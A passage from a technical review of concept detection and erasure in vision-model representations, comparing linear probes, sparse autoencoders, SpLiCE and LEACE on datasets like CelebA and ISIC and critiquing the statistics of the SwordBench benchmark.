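| Logistic regression | .90 | .88 | .91 | .89 | .91 | .89 |
| AurA | .86 | .83 | .87 | .80 | .86 | .83 |
| Difference-in-means | .85 | .83 | .86 | .81 | .86 | .82 |
| Difference-in-medians | .84 | .83 | .86 | .80 | .85 | .81 |
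| PCA | .75 | .68 | .75 | .54 | .68 | .49 |
| LAT | .63 | .56 | .66 | .53 | .63 | .49 |
| RBF-kernel SVM | .90 | .88 | .91 | – | .91 | – |
| TabPFN | .90 | .88 | .91 | – | .91 | – |

On CelebA, the SVM's average is 0.05 higher than that of difference-in-means with all three backbones, which is unlikely to be chance. The margin of error on both averages is about 0.03, but it reflects how some attributes are harder to detect than others, and every method is tested on the same attributes. The ISIC averages are much less certain because they cover only four concepts.

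Part of each CelebA score may come from recognising a person's sex, as in the moustache example, so a score of 0.85 or 0.90 is less impressive for some attributes than for others.

SwordBench also reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that have the concept) with recall (the share of images with the concept that are flagged). Flagging requires a threshold, which Zaigrajew and colleagues choose to maximise recall minus the false-alarm rate on the training images. On CelebA with DINOv2, the average F1 is 0.56 for the SVM and logistic regression, 0.49 for difference-in-means, 0.35 for PCA and 0.28 for LAT.

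F1 depends heavily on how common the concept is, so an F1 of 0.56 can accompany an AUC of 0.88. Suppose a detector flags 80% of images with a concept and 20% of images without it. Its F1 would be 0.80 for "mouth slightly open", which applies to 49.5% of CelebA's test faces. For moustaches, which appear on 3.9%, its F1 would be 0.24 because most of the flagged faces would be false alarms. This makes F1 hard to compare across concepts. F1 also adds little to the comparison of methods, since AUC accounts for more than 90% of its variation on CelebA and more than 60% on ISIC.

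### How many images a direction needs

Zaigrajew and colleagues refitted the methods on CelebA with between 10 and 500 images per group. The directions from LAT and from methods based on averages stabilised at around 300 images. At 500, the classifiers' AUC was still rising, and their directions for different attributes were still becoming less alike. On ImageNet-W, where the watermark is the same in every marked image, the directions based on averages stabilised after 50 to 100 images, while the classifiers' directions kept changing up to 500. Counterfactual pairs reduced the number of images needed.

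The gap makes sense given what each method has to estimate. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so going from 300 to 500 reduces it by less than a quarter. A classifier must also account for how the entries vary together, and 768 entries have 295,296 distinct variances and covariances. These are hard to estimate from 1,000 images, which Zaigrajew and colleagues give as a reason for leaving out LEACE, since it needs the covariance matrix.

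One of their measures of stability, the similarity between each direction and the one fitted on 500 images, must reach 1 at 500 whether or not the direction has stabilized, so it should be treated with caution. A better check is to fit the direction twice on separate sets of images and compare the results. For rare concepts, there may be no choice of method. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so an average is safer than a classifier with 768 weights.

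### Do nonlinear probes detect more?

If a backbone represents a concept in a curved or clustered way, a flat boundary will miss some of it. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore trained two nonlinear probes as an upper bound on detection. One is an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares images by distance and can draw curved boundaries. They tried 105 combinations of its settings. The other is TabPFN, which needs no tuning because it is a transformer already pre-trained for classification on small tables of data.

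On CelebA, the averages for the two nonlinear probes match those of the linear SVM and logistic regression to two decimal places. Zaigrajew and colleagues also state that a statistical test finds no significant difference between the linear and nonlinear methods on either CelebA or ISIC, but their p-values support a weaker claim.

The methods are compared using a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference in AUC between two methods for each concept, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. ISIC has only four concepts, so there are 16 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely if the methods are equally good. In two of these patterns, one method wins on all four concepts. These are the most extreme outcomes, so the p-value can't go below 2/16 = 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the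 differences are.

The comparison between logistic regression and TabPFN with SigLIP has exactly this minimum p-value, which means that one of them did better on all four artifacts. Every comparison involving logistic regression on sparse-autoencoder features also has this p-value. That method does worse than the ordinary linear methods, but the ISIC test found no significant difference there either, so the lack of a significant difference between the linear and nonlinear methods on ISIC is not evidence that they perform equally well.

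With 39 attributes, CelebA allows a real test, and its p-values do not all agree with the claim.

| Backbone | SVM against TabPFN | SVM against RBF | Logistic regression against TabPFN | Logistic regression against RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | .070 | .007 | .918 | .127 |
| DINOv2 | .000 | .329 | .595 | .001 |
| SigLIP | .512 | .054 | .634 | .104 |

Three of the twelve comparisons have p-values below 0.05. The two smallest, both with DINOv2, remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. But the attributes are not independent, since they describe the same faces and often occur together, so these p-values probably overstate the evidence somewhat.

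The p-values do not show which probe did better. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe the nonlinear probes as winning on slightly more attributes overall, and TabPFN generally does better than the RBF kernel. With DINOv2, the pattern would be consistent with TabPFN beating the linear SVM and logistic regression beating the RBF kernel, in which case neither the linear nor the nonlinear probes would be clearly better. The differences are small in any case, since averages that round to the same two decimals are less than 0.01 apart.

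The claim that linear probes match nonlinear ones therefore holds on CelebA in practice, because a nonlinear probe gains almost nothing on average, but it does not hold statistically. The question remains open for ISIC. A confidence interval for the average difference would have been more informative than either test.

The nonlinear scores are also an upper limit only for probes trained on about 1,000 images. CelebA has 162,770 training faces, and a flexible probe trained on all of them might find structure that a small sample cannot reveal. Even if linear and nonlinear probes score the same before removal, a nonlinear probe might still find the concept afterwards. The representation could encode the concept both linearly and nonlinearly, and a projection might remove only the linear encoding.

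### What a high AUC says about removal

A high AUC on images not used for fitting shows that the concept, or something that accompanies it, can be read linearly from the representation. That is a good reason to try removing the concept, but it does not show that the vector is the right one to subtract. In the watermark example, scores along (1, 0) are 0 or 0.6 for unmarked images and 1 or 1.6 for marked ones. Scores along (0.8, −0.6) are 0 for unmarked images and 0.8 for marked ones. Both directions have an AUC of 1, but only subtracting the first removes the watermark completely.

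Concept vectors in trained networks can also change direction substantially with little effect on AUC. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) started with pattern-based vectors for CelebA attributes, many of which overlapped, such as those for "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They then adjusted the vectors for 300 rounds with a penalty on overlap. The vectors ended up almost perpendicular to one another, yet the average AUC barely fell. Erogullari and colleagues consider this a good result because they use AUC as a proxy for whether a direction is correct. But if vectors can move that much with little effect on AUC, it is a weak test of where they should point.

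Pahde and colleagues tested the consequences by fine-tuning networks to ignore a given direction rather than projecting it out. Before the correction, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the evidence behind VGG16's predictions on stamped skin images, as measured by tracing predictions back to pixels. Directions from four kinds of linear classifier reduced this to 54–60%, while the pattern-based direction reduced it to 26%, despite its lower AUC. With ResNet18, the pattern-based direction raised accuracy on stamped images from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for the classifiers. But it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%, a loss the classifiers mostly avoided.

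Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier directions for deciding whether a concept is present, and pattern-based directions for measuring or correcting a network's reliance on it. The watermark example suggests that pattern-based directions should be used this way only when other attributes are about equally common in both groups. Where that isn't possible, AUC can still help rule out a concept that no method detects, but choosing between directions requires testing the edited representations.

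## Finding the concept with sparse autoencoders

A linear method produces a single vector per concept, and the vector that detects the concept best is often the wrong one to subtract. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns two vectors for every feature, one that detects the feature and one that describes what it adds to the representation. In principle, this allows cleaner removal than a projection. But this works only if the SAE has learned features for the concept and a researcher can find them among thousands of others.

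### From a representation to features and back

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a TopK SAE for each backbone. It processes a representation h in three steps:

z_pre = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + b_enc)

z = TopK(z_pre, 64)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from h and takes the dot product of the result with each of the 24,576 rows of W_enc. It then adds a constant for each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps only the 64 largest activations, and the decoder combines the matching columns of W_dec into the reconstruction ĥ. The software that Zaigrajew and colleagues used omits the final "+ b", which they acknowledge may make the average representation harder to reproduce.

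The training loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus a very small penalty that revives features that have stopped activating. Training makes 50 passes over the representations of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried keeping 32 or 128 activations, and chose 64 as a compromise between accuracy and sparsity.

The invented example with two numbers per image shows what an ideal SAE could do. The watermark adds (1, 0) and pointed ears add (0.6, 0.8), so these would be the two decoder vectors. The encoder vectors would be (1, −0.75) for the watermark and (0, 1.25) for the ears, because each gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. An image with both features has the representation (1.6, 0.8), and its watermark activation is 1.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 1. Subtracting 1 × (1, 0) leaves (0.6, 0.8), the representation of an image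 with ears only. On an image without the watermark, the activation is 0 and nothing changes. Neither of the projections tried earlier could both remove the watermark without altering the ears and leave images without the watermark unchanged.

### Editing features or extracting a direction

To remove a concept that a set of features S represents, we can set their activations to zero and decode the others. The trouble is that ĥ already differs from h before any edit, so the downstream classifier receives the reconstruction error along with the removal. Adding the error h − ĥ back to the result solves this, and the edit becomes

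h̄ = h − Σ z_i d_i, summed over the features in S

where d_i is the decoder vector of feature *i*. This leaves an image unchanged if none of the selected features is active on it.

The alternative is to combine the selected vectors into one direction, v = Σ w_i d_i, and project it out. SwordBench does this for all its SAE methods, so it tests SAEs only as a source of directions. It does not test the activation-dependent edit, which is arguably the main reason to use SAEs. In the example, the watermark's decoder vector is (1, 0) and its encoder vector, scaled to length one, is (0.8, −0.6), which are the same two imperfect choices as before.

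### What the reconstruction loses

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is R², the share of the variation among representations that the reconstruction captures. The table gives R² for SwordBench's SAEs. For the four natural collections listed below ImageNet, the values are for images with the concept, and the values for images without it are within 0.01 of these.

| Images | CLIP | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
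|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | .91 | .80 | .92 |
| CelebA | .89 | .85 | .91 |
| CounterAnimal | .92 | .77 | .94 |
| Waterbirds | .89 | .71 | .91 |
| ISIC | .86 | .69 | .89 |
| ImageNet-W, clean | .92 | – | .93 |
| ImageNet-W, watermarked | .87 | – | .91 |

With DINOv2 on ISIC, the SAE's reconstruction misses 31% of the variation. If a researcher edits these features and decodes them without adding the error back, the classifier loses that information on every image, including those without a ruler. Any drop in accuracy would then reflect both the removal and the SAE's reconstruction error. A simple control is to decode the unedited features and measure accuracy on the result.

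Adding the error back avoids this loss, but the error may contain part of the concept. CLIP's R² gives some evidence of this for watermarks, falling from .92 on clean images to .87 on marked ones, though the comparison is not exact because R² is relative to the variation within each group. If part of the watermark is in the error, adding the error back restores that part, no matter how well the features are chosen.

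Skin close-ups are probably rare in a collection of captioned web images, which may partly explain the poor result on ISIC. But SigLIP's SAE was trained on the same images and still reaches .89 there, so the training data can't be the whole explanation.

### Choosing the features

To find a concept's features, a researcher encodes images with and without the concept and compares the activations. The simplest method takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups and decodes it. Since decoding is linear and the offset cancels out,

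W_dec (average z with the concept − average z without it) = average ĥ with the concept − average ĥ without it

The result is the difference-in-means direction computed on reconstructions instead of the original representations, so without some selection of features, the SAE only adds reconstruction error.

Using medians instead does select features, but not sensibly. A feature active on fewer than half the images in each group has a median of zero in both, so it is excluded however well it detects the concept. With 64 of 24,576 features active at a time, the average feature is active on only 0.26% of images. Excluding these rarely active features is probably why the median version detects concepts worse.

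*Sparse activation steering* (SAS), which Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues developed for language models, keeps features that are active above a certain frequency. It discards any that are active in both groups, on the assumption that they represent context, and computes a difference-in-means from the rest. Zaigrajew and colleagues try thresholds from 30% to 100% for each concept and keep the one with the best AUC on held-out images. Because the search starts at 30%, a feature for one style of moustache that occurs on a fifth of moustached faces is always excluded. Discarding shared features can also remove useful ones, such as a feature that is active on 90% of the images with the concept and 40% of the others.

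Logistic regression can select the features itself if it penalises the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which drives most weights to exactly zero. SwordBench decodes the remaining weights into a direction, but this direction does not reproduce the classifier's scores. The classifier was trained on feature activations that are zero for most images, whereas the score along the direction is Σ w_i (d_i·h), and d_i·h is rarely zero even when feature *i* is inactive. The AUC of the direction may therefore understate how well the classifier detects the concept.

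SAE-AurA weights SAE features the way AurA weights the entries of a representation. If a feature is either on or off, and is on more often when the concept is present, its weight is the difference between how often it is on with the concept and without it. A feature that is on for 30% of moustached faces and 10% of other faces gets a weight of 0.2. Zaigrajew and colleagues convert the weights into a direction using either the decoder or the encoder vectors, and report the better result.

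The next table compares average AUCs for directions with and without the SAE. Select-and-project combines 16 features through their encoder vectors.

| Method | CelebA, CLIP | CelebA, DINOv2 | CelebA, SigLIP | ISIC, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | .90 | .88 | .91 | .91 |
| L1 logistic regression on SAE features | .87 | .84 | .88 | .84 |
| Select-and-project | .80 | .85 | .84 | .87 |
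| Difference-in-means | .85 | .83 | .86 | .86 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE features | .85 | .83 | .86 | .83 |
| Difference-in-medians | .84 | .83 | .86 | .85 |
| Difference-in-medians on SAE features | .77 | .78 | .81 | .74 |
| SAS | .80 | .79 | .85 | .75 |

None of the SAE methods detects concepts as well as ordinary logistic regression, including SAE-AurA, which scores .81 on CelebA and .83 on ISIC for DINOv2. The two versions of difference-in-means differ only in reconstruction error, so comparing them isolates its effect. On CelebA the error makes no visible difference, even for DINOv2. On ISIC, where DINOv2's reconstruction is much worse, the AUC falls from .86 to .83. However, some of these directions do little damage to other information, which is also part of the case for SAEs.

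### Select-and-project

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, question the habit of treating decoder vectors as the home of a feature's meaning. Their method selects 16 features, trains a logistic regression on the features' values before the activation function, and adds up the 16 encoder vectors e_i with the resulting weights. The sum is the direction to project out. Since

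Σ w_i (e_i·h) = (Σ w_i e_i)·h

this is a linear probe on the original representation, except that it has only 16 free weights. Bărbălau and colleagues argue that the restriction stops the probe from relying on accidental correlations, because it can use only what the selected features encode. This depends on the selection. If one of the 16 features responds to lipstick, a probe for gender can still use lipstick.

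They compared three ways of ranking features: by their weights in a linear probe, by how closely their values track CLIP's scores for how well images match prompts such as "a photo of a male", and by Stylist. Stylist measures how much a feature's values differ between the two groups using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to be moved to match the other.

Their main experiment removes gender from CLIP's representations of CelebA faces, using an SAE with 16,384 features trained on about 37 million images. They retrieved the 500 images that best matched a text query and compared the share of men and women among them with the share in the whole dataset, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are the same. To check that other information survived, they measured how well hair colour could still be predicted and reported the lowest AUC across combinations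 of gender and hair colour. In the last four rows of the table, Stylist chose the features.

| Removal | Gender imbalance (KL) | Hair colour, worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | .114 | .755 |
| Direction from an ordinary linear probe | .146 | .754 |
| Zeroing 16 features chosen by a probe | .260 | .521 |
| Zeroing 16 features chosen by Stylist | .061 | .528 |
| Projecting out all 16 decoder vectors | .067 | .652 |
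| Projecting out all 16 encoder vectors | .035 | .629 |
| Projecting out one combined decoder direction | .099 | .752 |
| Projecting out one combined encoder direction | .079 | .752 |

Bărbălau and colleagues report that their method, select-and-project, improves on conventional SAE use by a factor of up to 3.2. This factor compares an imbalance of .260 for the conventional method with .079 for theirs, but the conventional method more than doubled the imbalance measured with no removal. Compared with no removal, select-and-project reduces the imbalance by about 30% and hardly affects hair colour, but it is far from removing gender. A balanced set of retrieved images also doesn't show that a new probe could no longer predict gender from the representations.

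The advantage of encoder vectors over decoder vectors is also smaller than the reported factor of 1.9 suggests. That factor comes from projecting out all 16 vectors, which seriously damages the representation of hair colour. Projecting out one combined direction avoids this damage and gives an imbalance of .079 for the encoder and .099 for the decoder. When the features were chosen with a linear probe instead of Stylist, the two were practically equal (.104 and .103).

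Bărbălau and colleagues think the damage occurs because the features represent mixtures such as "human and male" or "human and female". Projecting out all of them removes much of what the faces have in common, including hair. The combined direction gives positive weights to features for one gender and negative weights to features for the other, so the shared "human" part largely cancels out. Bărbălau and colleagues zeroed features by subtracting the features' contributions from the original representation, which keeps the error term, so reconstruction error does not explain why zeroing gave poor results.

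They also tested retrieval on FairFace, a demographically balanced set of more than 100,000 faces, using queries such as "burglar" and "violent person". Imbalance fell from .130 to .048. But this matches the result for projecting out all 16 encoder vectors separately, which lowered the hair-colour AUC on CelebA from .755 to .629. FairFace has labels only for race, gender and age, so they could not measure a similar loss there.

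Combining select-and-project with BendVLM, a method that edits the text queries, gave the lowest imbalance on both datasets. On CelebA, imbalance fell from .019 with BendVLM alone to .010 with the combination. On FairFace, it fell from .010 to .008, which is within the margin of error.

### A dictionary of words

Nothing in an SAE says which of its features stands for a watermark. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings* (SpLiCE) by using words as the dictionary. CLIP's text encoder places words in the same space as images, so every word in a large vocabulary already has a vector. SpLiCE looks for a short list of words whose vectors add up to roughly the image's representation, by minimising

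‖h − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁, with no negative weights

The columns of C are the word vectors, w contains their weights, and a larger λ gives a shorter list. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from h and the average word vector from each column.

A watermarked photograph of a cat might then become a weighted sum of "cat", "sofa" and "watermark". To remove the watermark, we would set its weight to zero and add up the rest. This method needs no labelled images, and anyone can read the list of concepts and see what the edit will change.

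The method depends on a shared space for text and images, so it can't be applied to DINOv2. Like an SAE, it has reconstruction error, because the sum leaves out visual details that no word in the vocabulary describes. Deleting "watermark" also leaves some of the watermark's weight in place if synonyms such as "logo" and "lettering" carry part of it.

Bărbălau and colleagues' results also suggest caution about relying on CLIP to connect words to images. When they used text prompts to choose SAE features and projected out all 16 encoder vectors, gender imbalance rose from .114 to .165 on CelebA and from .130 to .346 on FairFace. These results show that a plausible prompt can select the wrong features, though they do not measure SpLiCE's performance, because SpLiCE uses text differently.

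### How specific the features are

An edit to a feature is precise only if the feature responds to one thing. Pach, Karthik and colleagues measure this with a monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score is the average similarity between the DINOv2 representations of each pair of images, with more weight for pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. To check the score, they showed people sets of images for two features and asked which set was more focused on a single concept. People agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases, ranging from 57% when the two features' scores were almost equal to 100% when they were far apart.

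The entries of CLIP's own representation score at most 0.01 in the layers Pach and colleagues tested, while the best SAE features score between 0.57 and 1.00. About 90% of features scored better even in an SAE with no more features than the representation has entries, so sparsity helps without a larger dictionary. But sparsity also reduces accuracy, with an R² of 0.31 for one active feature per image, compared with 0.75 for 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20, which gave 0.67.

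A high monosemanticity score means that the images activating a feature are alike, but the feature may still be inactive on many images that contain the concept. For example, a feature that responded to only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1 but be useless for removing a watermark from thousands of others.

Pach and colleagues also tested whether editing features changes the output of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They took 100 SAE features, gave each a negative activation, and had another language model judge LLaVA's descriptions. The edits removed the intended concept in 64.4% of cases, about as often as difference-in-means (64.0%). But LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly in 81.4% of cases, compared with 38.7% for difference-in-means.

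This is the best evidence here that SAE edits can be more selective than linear ones on images. But the comparison favours the SAE, because the experiment took its concepts from the SAE's features. Someone who wants to remove rulers has to start with the concept, and the SAE may have no single feature for it.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features have a clear effect on CLIP's output. They raised one feature at a time to a very high activation and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes, so a feature that moves all the probability onto *n* words equally scores about 1/n. Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability onto a single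 word.

The proportion was similar for the network's ordinary neurons. The SAE's advantage is that it has 49,152 features, while the layer has 768 neurons. In samples of a quarter of each, the features covered about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50, so 64 times as many units gave about 11 times the coverage. These results come from turning features up, and turning a feature down may not remove the concept, especially if other features also represent it.

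Joseph and colleagues tested removal separately, by zeroing the features that were more active on images with an unwanted concept. On CelebA, they suppressed blond hair to improve gender classification. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, while zeroing random features had almost no effect. All the accuracies they report for this group are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that it contains 180 faces and that the improvement amounts to six more correct classifications. When they accepted a loss of up to four points in other groups on the validation images, the worst-off group's accuracy reached 86.7%.

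On Waterbirds, suppressing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% with the looser rule. The best results came from editing layers 2 and 5. Edits to the last layer helped little or not at all, which is relevant to SwordBench because it edits only the final representation. SAEs trained on CelebA or Waterbirds did no better than SAEs trained on ImageNet, so matching the training data to the task does not reliably help.

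Their third test is closest to the watermark problem. They wrote misleading words on photographs, found the features that responded to text, and zeroed them in the last layer. On three sets of such images, CLIP's accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. The edit involved 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, so this SAE evidently represents "text in the image" with more than one feature.

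### Evidence from language models

Much of the scepticism about SAEs comes from work on text. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with simpler methods on Google's Gemma 2 language models. Difference-in-means and similar methods were best at detecting concepts, prompting was best at steering the model's output, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

The detection result partly carries over to images. On CelebA and ISIC, SAE directions also fail to beat simple methods, although the best simple methods there are trained classifiers, not difference-in-means. The steering result carries over much less, because it concerns adding a concept to generated text, where a prompt is an obvious alternative. A classifier that receives only a vector cannot be prompted in this way.

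*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, includes a test closer to concept removal, called targeted probe perturbation. It starts with a linear probe for each of several classes. For each class, it zeroes the SAE features most important to that class's probe and measures how much every probe's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others, so it is high only when the edits affect the targeted class much more than the others.

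This procedure needs only labels, so it would work on CelebA's attributes with hardly any changes. It would also test the activation-dependent edits that SwordBench leaves out. But correlated attributes would complicate the score, since removing moustaches should affect a probe for "male" if that probe relies on them. The test doesn't retrain the probes after the edit, so a large drop in their performance doesn't prove that the information is gone.

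Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input from nested subsets of features as well as from the whole dictionary. SAEBench found that they did much better than other designs on tests of this kind, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Pach and colleagues likewise found higher monosemanticity scores for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP, with R² about two or three points lower. SwordBench uses plain TopK SAEs, chosen partly for how well they reconstruct their input, so its results may understate what SAEs can do.

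Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether each SAE feature represents only one concept and, separately, whether only one feature represents each concept. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), passed them through two language models, and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations.

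Most features represented only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. A monosemanticity score doesn't measure this spread, because each of the ten may be perfectly specific. For example, if one feature responds to watermarks on dark backgrounds and another to watermarks on snow, zeroing either one leaves the watermark represented in the other kind of image.

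The finding fits what Joseph and colleagues saw with text in images, and it supports combining features rather than picking the single best one. The number ten should not be carried over, since it comes from simple generated sentences and depends on the SAE. Still, the finding suggests that the fixed 16 features in select-and-project may be too many for some visual concepts and too few for others.

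Mueller and colleagues also varied how often two concepts occurred together in the training data. Supervised linear probes identified the concepts better than SAEs until the correlation reached about 0.9, and Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. This advice applies to most of the removals considered here, since concepts such as watermarks and rulers are known in advance. The exception in their tests was an SAE trained on the differences between paired inputs, which maintained its performance even when the concepts were perfectly correlated. Counterfactual images could provide such pairs for vision models, at least for concepts that a program can add to a photograph.

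Mueller and colleagues steered the feature that best matched each concept and found that this often changed several other concepts, even though the features hardly interacted with one another. Pach and colleagues similarly found that steering a feature for golden retrievers made LLaVA mention dogs of any kind. Editing a feature that is active for only one concept can therefore still affect others, so the side effects have to be measured on the downstream task.

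## Ways of removing the concept, and what each guarantees

SwordBench removes every concept with a single orthogonal projection. Other operations use directions differently, so a vector that works badly in a projection can be useful in another operation. Some of these operations also come with a proof that linear classifiers can't use the concept afterwards.

### Subtracting a fixed amount

The simplest edit is steering with the same negative α for every image:

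h̄ = h + αv

The strength α needs tuning because too small a value leaves some of the concept's effect in place and too large a value damages other information. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid this edit because there is no agreed way to choose α when several metrics matter. If α is tuned separately for each metric, the scores come from different edits, and tuning it for a combined score requires deciding how much each metric counts.

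A fixed subtraction also removes no information. It moves every image by the same vector, so marked images stay as far from unmarked ones as before, and a new probe can separate them equally well with an adjusted threshold. The edit can still help a frozen classifier by moving marked images back across its decision boundary, but it moves unmarked images just as far.

### Projecting to zero or to the mean

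An orthogonal projection needs no tuning. The usual formula, h − (v·h)v, sets each image's component along v to zero, but zero may not be a typical value. If the average representation m has a component of 5 along v, the projection moves a typical image by about 5 units even when the concept is absent. The alternative is to set the component to its average:

h − (v·(h − m)) v = h − (v·h) v + (v·m) v

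The last term does not depend on h, so the two versions differ by the same constant vector for every image.

Projecting to zero instead of to the mean shifts every representation by the same amount. A new probe can compensate for this shift, but a frozen classifier cannot. If the classifier is linear with weights w, the shift lowers every score by (v·m)(w·v). *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that projecting to the mean changes the representations least. Projecting to zero adds (v·m)² to the mean squared change.

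SwordBench sets the component along the concept direction to zero. This can shift the representations, so some of the accuracy lost on images without the concept may come from the shift instead of from lost information. Repeating the experiments with the component set to its mean would show how much. Another option is to set it to its average over images without the concept, which keeps those images closer to the representations the frozen classifier was trained on.

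### When linear classifiers gain nothing

A concept is *linearly guarded* when no linear classifier can predict it with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The definition covers convex losses, including those of logistic regression and the SVM. Belrose and colleagues prove that, for class labels, linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average representation, which for two classes means m₁ = m₀.

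If all classes have the same average representation, a linear classifier can't achieve a lower expected convex loss than one that gives every image the same score. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for the class's average representation, so every class gets the same average score. With a convex loss, variation around that average can never lower the expected loss.

For the converse, start logistic regression at the best constant guess, where every image gets the concept's overall frequency p as its probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

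E[(p − y) h] = −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

If the averages differ, this gradient is not zero, and a small step against it lowers the loss. Some linear classifier therefore does better than the constant guess.

When an edit applies a linear map and adds a constant, the new class averages are the old ones with the same edit applied. The edit therefore guards the concept exactly when the linear map sends m₁ − m₀, the difference between the class averages, to zero. Among orthogonal projections that remove a single direction, only the one that removes the direction of this difference meets the condition. Difference-in-means, FastCAV and the pattern-based direction therefore have this guarantee in SwordBench, while the SVM and logistic regression generally do not. The guarantee is exact only for the images used to compute the averages. Because those averages are estimates, a small difference between the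 class averages remains on new images.

### The best detector is not always the direction to remove

Suppose each representation has two numbers, x1 and x2, and half the images contain the concept. The average representation is (0.5, 0.4) for images with the concept and (−0.5, −0.4) for images without it, so the overall average is zero and the mean difference is (1, 0.8). Within each class, x1 and x2 are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8.

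Images with the concept have a higher x2, but only by the amount their higher x1 predicts. Adding x2 to a classifier that already uses x1 therefore doesn't improve it. With enough data, logistic regression finds the direction (1, 0), which has an AUC of .76.

Projecting out (1, 0) removes x1 but leaves x2 unchanged, and the mean of x2 still differs by 0.8 between the classes. The original classifier gave x2 no weight because it was redundant with x1. Once x1 is gone, a new probe can use x2 instead and reach an AUC of .71.

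Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with such substitutes by training a new classifier in each round and projecting out its direction. Here the second classifier finds the direction (0, 1), and removing it leaves (0, 0) for every image, which erases all other information along with the concept.

R-LACE instead looks for the projection that maximises a linear classifier's lowest achievable loss. With two classes and one direction to remove, the theorem gives the ideal direction as the difference between the class means. In this case, R-LACE uses repeated optimisation to approximate a vector that can be computed directly.

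LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, maps (x1, x2) to (0, x2 − 0.8·x1). The table compares the edits.

| Edit | Result | Mean difference left | AUC of a new linear probe | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x1, x2) | (1, 0.8) | .76 | 0 |
| Project out (1, 0) | (0, x2) | (0, 0.8) | .71 | 1.25 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | .50 | 2.41 |
| Project out the mean difference | (0.39·x1 − 0.49·x2, 0.61·x2 − 0.49·x1) | (0, 0) | .50 | 2.19 |
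| LEACE | (0, x2 − 0.8·x1) | (0, 0) | .50 | 2.05 |

The mean difference is a slightly worse detector than (1, 0), with an AUC of .75. Yet removing the mean difference eliminates the concept, whereas a new probe can still detect the concept almost as well after (1, 0) is removed.

### How LEACE works

For two classes, let δ = m₁ − m₀ be the mean difference and C the covariance matrix of the representations. LEACE computes u = C⁻¹δ and edits each image as follows:

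r(h) = h − [u·(h − m) / (u·δ)] δ

The vector u is a linear detector that accounts for how the entries vary together. In the example, it points along (1, 0), so LEACE measures x1 and subtracts x1 × (1, 0.8). LEACE measures the concept with the detector and subtracts a multiple of the mean difference, whereas an orthogonal projection uses the same vector for both steps. A sparse autoencoder also uses separate vectors, measuring with the encoder vector and subtracting a multiple of the decoder vector. For more than two classes, LEACE rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions related to the labels, and reverses the rescaling.

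In the watermark example, when watermarks and pointed ears occur independently, u points along the ideal watermark detector (0.8, −0.6), and δ is the watermark vector (1, 0). LEACE then makes the marked and unmarked versions of an image identical and preserves the full difference between images with and without pointed ears. If we replace m in the formula with the average of the unmarked images, those images don't change.

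Belrose and colleagues prove that, among all edits of this type that guard the concept, LEACE has the smallest mean squared change. Earlier work used orthogonal projections because they move a point to the nearest position on a given line or plane. But linear guardedness only determines what the edit must delete, not where the edited representations must land, and LEACE puts them where the least movement is required. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, describe ordinary projection along the mean difference as a special case of LEACE. Their proof assumes that the representations have mean zero and that their entries are uncorrelated with variance 1, which is unlikely to hold for representations from trained backbones.

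In tests on the language model BERT, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced the accuracy of a gender classifier to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about 100 times as long. To remove part-of-speech information, LEACE deleted 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common label.

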